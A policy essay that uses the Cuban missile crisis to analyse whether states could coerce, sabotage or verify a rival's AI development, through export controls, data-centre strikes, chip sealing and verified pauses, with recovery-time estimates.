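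The United States was also much stronger than the Soviet Union around Cuba. Its planes could fly from Florida, while Soviet reinforcements would have had to cross an ocean that the American navy largely controlled. Khrushchev could challenge the quarantine only by starting a fight he would probably lose, or by retaliating elsewhere, such as in West Berlin, and risking a much larger war.

Kennedy also had regional backing. On 23 October, the council of the Organization of American States (OAS), the hemisphere's main political body, called for the immediate dismantling and withdrawal of the missiles. The vote was 19 to none, with Uruguay abstaining, according to a journal summary now online as *Organization of American States* (2009). In the text sent to the United Nations, the council cited articles 6 and 8 of the Rio Treaty, the region's 1947 mutual defence pact. Article 6 covers threats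 to peace other than an armed attack, and article 8 lists the measures members may take, up to armed force. The council recommended such measures to stop Cuba from receiving more Soviet arms and to keep the missiles there from becoming "an active threat".

The vote was useful because the usual legal grounds for using force were weak or missing. The Soviet Union had not attacked anyone, and it could veto any resolution in the UN Security Council. The OAS undertook only to inform the Security Council, not to ask its permission. Lawyers could object that the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement by regional bodies, but Kennedy at least had a treaty to cite. Re's *The Quarantine of Cuba in International Law* begins with the passage of Kennedy's address accusing the Soviets of defying the Rio pact, the UN Charter and a joint resolution of Congress.

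Khrushchev rejected all of this, writing to Kennedy on 24 October that the OAS had no authority to make such a decision. Three days later he pointed out that Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, hosted American missiles. Cuba was a sovereign state and could accept Soviet weapons just as lawfully. This was a strong legal reply, and Kennedy partly conceded the point when he secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev still withdrew his missiles because he was much weaker around Cuba and could meet Kennedy's demand without closing any factories at home.

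### The same demand to a great power at home

China or the United States could make Khrushchev's legal argument from a stronger position than he had. A country that develops AI on its own territory doesn't need a host's permission and doesn't currently break any treaty. No regional body could plausibly authorise force against either country, and both can veto Security Council resolutions.

The
closest parallel to the sea route Kennedy restricted is the trade in advanced chips. Like the quarantine, American export controls keep new equipment from arriving but leave a rival with what it already has. China has no similar hold on American supplies unless it can gain control of Taiwan's chip factories. The navy could let grain through to Cuba and turn back missiles, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a chip will help train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

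Giving in would also require a far greater sacrifice. Khrushchev had to order his own officers to pack up military equipment. An American president who accepted a demand to halt AI development would have to stop private companies from doing work that they and their investors had already paid for. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A president who closed Amazon's data centres because China had threatened to bomb them would probably not stay in office for long.

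*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state might still gamble on a limited attack against data centres and chip factories if it expected superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the other side would hold back because it also wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

Leaders could well reason this way, but Kennedy would have had a better chance of keeping an air strike limited. American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers in Cuba, but Khrushchev could still have chosen not to treat this as an attack on the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders would not have that choice if missiles hit Inner Mongolia, and they might not know until impact whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The intervention exercise that CNAS recommends would have to start from a much lower chance of keeping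 a strike limited.

### Telling military from civilian technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so being dual-use does not by itself set AI apart from missiles. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They compared two dozen weapon technologies along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it to the other use. If the two uses look alike, a rival has to inspect more closely to detect cheating.

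Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about things the agreement does not cover. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may learn a lot about the country's other weapons and commercial secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
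|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States agreed limits and at first needed no inspectors | Warships and aircraft. States agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons. States agreed almost nothing |

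Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone" for arms control, because states will not allow the inspections that an agreement would need.

Missiles were sometimes hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two sides had put their missiles in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. The location of the missiles in 1962 also mattered because Cuba had no space programme, so nobody could mistake a large rocket there for a civilian one. A photograph of the same rocket inside the Soviet Union might have started an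 argument about its purpose.

A dispute over the American space shuttle better shows how a demand about AI might go. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the ban cover the shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian and refused to limit it, but they struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Later talks in the 1980s failed as well. The two sides could not settle the dispute, even though the Soviets may have been sincere and the Americans were largely right about what the shuttle was for.

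In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same algorithm can manage a supply chain or a swarm of armed drones, and an army might convert it from civilian to military use in hours. An inspector might need to see a model's algorithms and training data to check what it is for, and no leading developer would willingly show those to a rival.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that would deliberately make military AI recognisable, using watermarks, special chips or separate networks. The superpowers set a partial precedent when they moved their missiles into silos for protection, which also made the missiles easier to identify. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that the first country to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage. They concede that if it did, the temptation to cheat could be too strong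 for any agreement. Their proposal might therefore help with armed drones, but it does little for a leader who fears a decisive strategic advantage, because that fear is about a general model, which a company might have built entirely for its customers.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman use the same two dimensions and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that states cannot control AI in general, but think a project to build superintelligence would be "highly distinguishable" and separate from the rest of the economy. It would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable chips, and satellites could watch their construction. No businesses would depend on it yet. Governments could also keep its computers away from those that run military AI, so inspectors would see few other secrets.

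A demand that a company close its data centres would be easy to check but ruinous to accept, because customers depend on them. A rival could instead demand only that the company not train its next model. This would do much less harm, since customers could go on using the present model, but it would be very hard to check, because the company can train the next model on the machines that serve those customers. Dean and Larsen's two imaginary companies, one racing and one slowing down, could have had identical buildings.

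Katzke and Futerman warned in a footnote that their claim would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. Both have partly happened since 2024. Many of Anthropic's models also needed less computation than outsiders had assumed.

Military and civilian computing have also become harder to separate. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reports for the business magazine Fortune that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run Claude for some intelligence work. Keeping frontier model training apart from military systems would probably take more than the "relatively minor efforts" that Katzke and Futerman expected, though this does not prove that anyone trains frontier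 models beside military systems.

They have another answer, which is that verification could be far from perfect. They think both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, so each needs only enough confidence that the other is holding back. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint is the better choice when

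10q > 2q + (1 − q)

or when q is above one in nine. Poor evidence would often be enough for that.

The result depends heavily on valuing a win at 2. Katzke and Futerman think that winning the race would be worth little, because the winner might lose control of its AI or see its own political system overturned. A leader who dismissed these dangers might value winning at 9, and q would then have to be above one half. The leaders most tempted by a decisive lead would therefore need the clearest evidence about their rivals, which is hard to get because data centres have both civilian and military uses.

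### Data centres away from cities

MAIM's proponents want states to build large AI data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from their main cities. An attack on one would then kill fewer civilians and might put less pressure on the victim to retaliate. They also want inspections, so that states can spare data centres that only serve consumers.

Remote data centres might also make dangerous projects easier to recognise, if developers used them only for training. But the sites would still be on the rival's soil, and their owners would have to leave expensive chips idle between training runs, since renting them out to customers would make the sites' purpose ambiguous again.

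Lower casualties would also make an attack more tempting. Suppose that moving the data centre cut the harm from attacking in the earlier model from 30 to 20. An attack that averts 90 percent of the loss would then be justified at a 22 percent probability of a decisive advance, down from 33 percent. MAIM's proponents might welcome this because it makes the threat more believable, but it would also lead to more attacks on projects that were never dangerous.

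### Iran's attacks on Amazon

States have already begun to bomb data centres. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that a third drone came down near another in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again later that month, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

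These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn found that the strikes had disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, but nobody has established whether they affected any American military computing.

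The attacks weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that a strong norm protects data centres from missiles. Iran broke the norm within days of going to war and justified the attacks by citing the data centres' dual use. The attacks also support the view that such sites are easy to damage. Their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling units. Chris McGuire, a former American official, suggested that data centres in the Gulf might need missile defences. A rival might see such defences in the United States or China as preparation for a bid for dominance.

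But Iran was already under heavy American and Israeli bombing, so hitting Amazon's data centres added little to the danger it faced. A Chinese or American leader who bombed the other's data centres in peacetime would be starting a war. The countries that Iran hit had no nuclear weapons, and the United States, which did, suffered no damage at home. Iran also does not seem to have been trying to slow American AI. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and by September most of Amazon's customers there had moved their work to other regions, as Haranas reports.

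In one respect the Gulf data centres resemble the missiles in Cuba more than data centres in Virginia do, because an American company had put them on other countries' soil, within easy reach of an enemy. American companies plan to build much more there, including Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. A rival afraid of that campus could put pressure on the Emirates, block shipments of chips or demand that the Americans remove their equipment. Washington could put similar pressure on Malaysia over the data centres that Chinese companies rent there. Such demands could work much as Kennedy's did, but they would not affect the data centres each country has at home.

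## What could be undone once a rival has advanced

Closing or destroying a rival's domestic data centres would remove only part of what it had gained. The rival would still have its trained models, the methods used to make them and the people who understood those methods. Restoring the earlier balance would require dealing with all of these too, or at least stopping the rival from using them.

### Buildings and chips

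Hardware is the easiest part to take away. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claim that a single successful attack could leave a $2 billion data centre idle for six months to a year. The same report predicted that China, which supplies many of the replacement parts, would delay shipments if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. The United States could do something similar with chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, so China would probably take longer to replace lost chips.

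An attacker would have to destroy a great deal of hardware, however. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. A country has several kinds of AI chips, owned by different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move its training to the surviving sites and rebuild the others. The industry already builds quickly, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

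Delaney thinks nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could damage enough American electronics to set AI back by years. But a leader who ordered them would be starting a nuclear war to avoid losing the AI race.

### Model weights

Weights are much harder to remove, because a developer can keep copies in several places. RAND researchers describe weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A developer that lost a data centre but had a copy of the weights elsewhere would still have what those investments produced. Sabotage during training would also have a limited effect. Developers watch a model's performance closely as it trains, and Abecassis expects them to go back to the last good version if something goes wrong. They would lose only the work done since then.

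Delaney suggests that sabotage could also reduce a model's value without deleting anything. If China tampered with an American training run, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not trust the finished model with military work. That distrust could delay the most worrying uses, at least until the developer had checked the model or trained another.

Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. An ability that alarms a government might therefore be running on home computers within about a year. But one copy on a home computer is a much smaller threat than 10,000 copies doing research together, which would need many chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind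 even if it had the same models as the United States. Destroying a rival's chips would therefore limit what it could do with its weights, even though the weights survived.

A government could also narrow the gap by stealing a copy of the rival's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it reduces one state's advantage over another. But the rival would still have its model, so theft would not help a government that feared the model itself, for example because its developer might lose control of it.

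### Methods and people

The methods behind a model fit in a few documents and in the heads of the people who worked on it, and a rival that lost the documents would still know that such a model could be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that improvements in algorithms do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, so threats of sabotage might slow AI but could hardly halt it for good. Other developers also learn from a success. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that once somebody has demonstrated a frontier ability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as knowledge spreads and hardware improves.

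A rival's researchers would be the hardest part of its progress to remove decently or reliably. Delaney's list of possible Chinese measures includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, which would be an atrocity and would still leave their colleagues. An agreement could move researchers to other work, but they would keep their knowledge. After the Osirak raid, Iraq's scientists continued their nuclear work in secret and in greater numbers.

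When AI does most of a laboratory's research, many of its researchers are in effect files, which the laboratory can copy. But they need chips to run, whereas human scientists can keep thinking after a data centre is destroyed. An attack on hardware might therefore do more harm to an intelligence recursion than to an ordinary research programme, which strengthens the case for MAIM.

### How long the loss of hardware would last

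Better methods let a developer do more with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. It then estimates how much capability rises with training compute and how much it rises each year for other reasons. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

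Suppose that an attack leaves a rival with a share h of its computing power, and that its methods become g times as efficient each year. Its effective capacity, meaning computing power multiplied by efficiency, is back at the old level when

h × gᵗ = 1, or t = ln(1/h) / ln g

where t is in years. If the rival loses three quarters of its computing power, h is 0.25. With g at 6, t is 0.77, or about nine months. The rival would then be able to train the same models as before the attack without having bought one new chip.

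This calculation understates the delay because it assumes that research continues at its old pace, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. The table shows the effect of slower research. At half pace, the rival needs two years to make one year's gains. The threefold rate is an older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, and fifty-fold is the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

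| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research at old pace | At half pace | At quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 15 months | 30 months | 61 months |
| Sixfold | 9 months | 19 months | 37 months |
| Fifty-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 17 months |

The low end of Ho and colleagues' range is no gain, in which case the rival would never recover without new chips. Most of the uncertainty arises because they estimated the effect of compute from only three families of models, all made by Meta.

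The calculation also assumes that the rival rebuilds nothing, which overstates the delay. If its computing power had been growing 2.6-fold a year and it kept receiving as many new chips as before, it would regain its old effective capacity in under four months. An attacker would therefore need to cut off the supply of new chips as well as destroy the existing ones.

Running a model is getting cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If the whole drop came from greater efficiency, a rival left with a quarter of its chips could do as much work as before after six and a half months. But prices also reflect competition. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until others match it, which may be why the price falls fastest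 at first.

Other measurements give different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of solving problems fell each year by a factor of 24.5 on one mathematics test and about 3 on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate much more text as they reason. The 13-fold figure is therefore a reason to expect surviving chips to become more useful, but a poor basis for predicting when a rival would recover.

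The damaged rival could also regain its old abilities without regaining its lead. If it kept a quarter of its chips and improved its methods sixfold a year, it would regain those abilities in about nine months. But the attacker would presumably improve its own methods just as fast, and the rival would remain about nine months behind where it would otherwise have been until it replaced the chips. An attack might therefore do lasting good for a government that feared the rival's lead, but one that feared a particular ability, such as running a devastating cyberattack, would face the same danger again in about nine months.

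### When delay is enough

A nine-month setback to American AI would more than close a six-month lead over China, provided the United States did not set China back too. The delay could also give the two governments time to talk or prepare. Sytsma recommends using it to build defences, especially around the other things a person needs to cause harm with AI, since these may remain scarce after the models have spread.

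MAIM's proponents would say that if deterrence succeeds, there is nothing to reverse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that the threat of intervention alone could stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected others to respond strongly. Abecassis replies that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. To deter such a state, others might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous.

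The length of the delay an attack could impose therefore matters even for deterrence. With sixfold gains and research continuing at its old pace, an attacker would have to destroy 99.5 percent of the rival's computing power to cause a three-year delay with a single attack. If research slowed to a quarter of its old pace, destroying 75 percent would be enough. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and a leader would have to guess before attacking. This makes s, the share of the loss that an attack averts in the earlier model, very uncertain.

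An attacker could strike again whenever the rival recovered, but later attacks would probably be harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to help developers find and fix their security flaws, which could eventually leave missiles as the only effective threat. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a more resilient industry, which would also shorten the delay each attack causes.

### A verified pause

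Kennedy got the missiles out by agreement, and an agreement on AI could also last longer than the damage from an attack. The most ambitious version would be a verified pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause from 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only at audited sites, and researchers work in the open.

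Inspectors could check much of this, but both countries would keep their chips, weights and staff, so either could start training again within days of deciding to. The agreement would therefore depend on how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive lead. In the paper's model, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. After about 19 months, it is too short for the leader to count on responding to a secret advance in time. Limiting the trailing country's own research would lengthen the catch-up time again.

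Better methods would also make cheating easier to hide. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a secret project could train the same model after two years with a thirty-sixth of the computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power over time, or a very large amount from the start. They could instead try to stop research into better methods, but that would mean monitoring what people think about and write down.

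Each country could offer to restrain itself, but the leader would give up more than the follower. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push wary governments into accepting inspections. It might, but a threatened government could also suspect inspectors of gathering information for the next attack.

A pause would also leave each side where it was, so a rival would keep everything it had gained. Khrushchev's withdrawal, by contrast, returned the Soviet position in Cuba to roughly what it had been before the summer. A pause could prevent a decisive lead but would not undo one that already existed.

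### Inspecting data centres or sealing chips

A narrower agreement would let both countries keep using AI but stop them from training dangerous models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of this kind. Inspectors would continuously verify how each country used the chips at declared sites, through some combination of visits, tamper-proof cameras and devices built into the chips. The draft compares this monitoring to the round-the-clock surveillance that the IAEA already uses at nuclear sites. The treaty could also restrict the connections between chips, so that they could serve customers but not train a large model.

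In exchange for accepting inspection, a country could keep using its chips. The United States could also offer to relax its export controls, which China wants, although the extra chips would make any later breach more dangerous. A government that expelled the inspectors, as Iran in effect did after the bombing, could resume training as soon as it restored the connections. Physical restrictions would at least delay it more than a promise alone would.

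The inspectors would see only declared chips. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 100,000 chips, nearly as many as Huawei has at Horinger.

The closest physical parallel to crating up the missiles would be removing chips from data centres and sealing them, perhaps in a third country. Inspectors could count them much as American sailors counted missile transporters on departing ships, and the owner could not use them again without a visible breach. But sealing three quarters of a rival's chips, like destroying them, would leave it with the same weights, methods and people. On the same assumptions, it would recover its old capacity in about nine months. An agreement has the advantage that the two governments could seal more chips as methods improved, which would avoid another attack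 each time.

### Shared access

The leading country could also reduce its rival's fear by sharing what it has. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that the benefits will be shared. If China had access to the best American models on American servers, it could test them, but it could not tell whether the Americans were holding back a better one, as Anthropic did for much of the autumn of 2026. The US government could also cut off access at any moment.

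Handing China the weights would be a stronger assurance because the Americans could not take them back. Unlike the promises in Fearon's theory, it would not depend on their continued goodwill. But the weights would lose value as the Americans trained better models, so they would have to keep handing over new ones. They would also be giving away their companies' most valuable property, which a hostile government could use to do harm. China could offer inspections and an end to sabotage in return, but it is hard to imagine Congress accepting the trade.

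Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence. Staff from both countries would know how far the work had progressed, which would remove much of the guesswork. But if the partnership broke down, each country's researchers would take home everything they had learned.

### Time bought by a partial measure

The quarantine removed no missiles, but Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on terms within a week of its announcement. A temporary freeze on the largest training runs might likewise allow time for negotiation, and it would cost a developer much less than closing its data centres. Anthropic chose in November to delay a training run by at least six weeks, so companies can evidently withstand a freeze of about that length.

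A rival would also gain little during a short freeze. If it stopped training for two months but continued its research, its methods would become about 35 percent more efficient, assuming sixfold yearly gains. It could then train its next model with about a quarter less computing power, a real advantage but probably not a decisive one. During an intelligence recursion running at ten times the normal pace, the same two months would bring 20 months of progress. A freeze would then also have to cover the AI systems doing the research, and inspectors would need access to the laboratory to verify compliance.

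Stopping chip shipments looks more like the quarantine but would do less in a short crisis. At the recent rate of growth, a two-month embargo would deny a rival about 17 percent more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better methods would still raise capabilities at a little over half the recent rate. An embargo could weaken a rival over several years, but it would put little pressure on a government that expected to have superintelligence within months.

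Any freeze would also have to last long enough for the two governments to agree on something better. In 1962 the Soviets already had the ships to take the missiles away, and the Americans had the planes to watch them leave. Inspecting AI would require cameras, modified chips and access to hundreds of sites, which could take months or years to arrange. To settle a crisis during a freeze of a few weeks, governments would need to have designed the inspections and installed some of the equipment beforehand.
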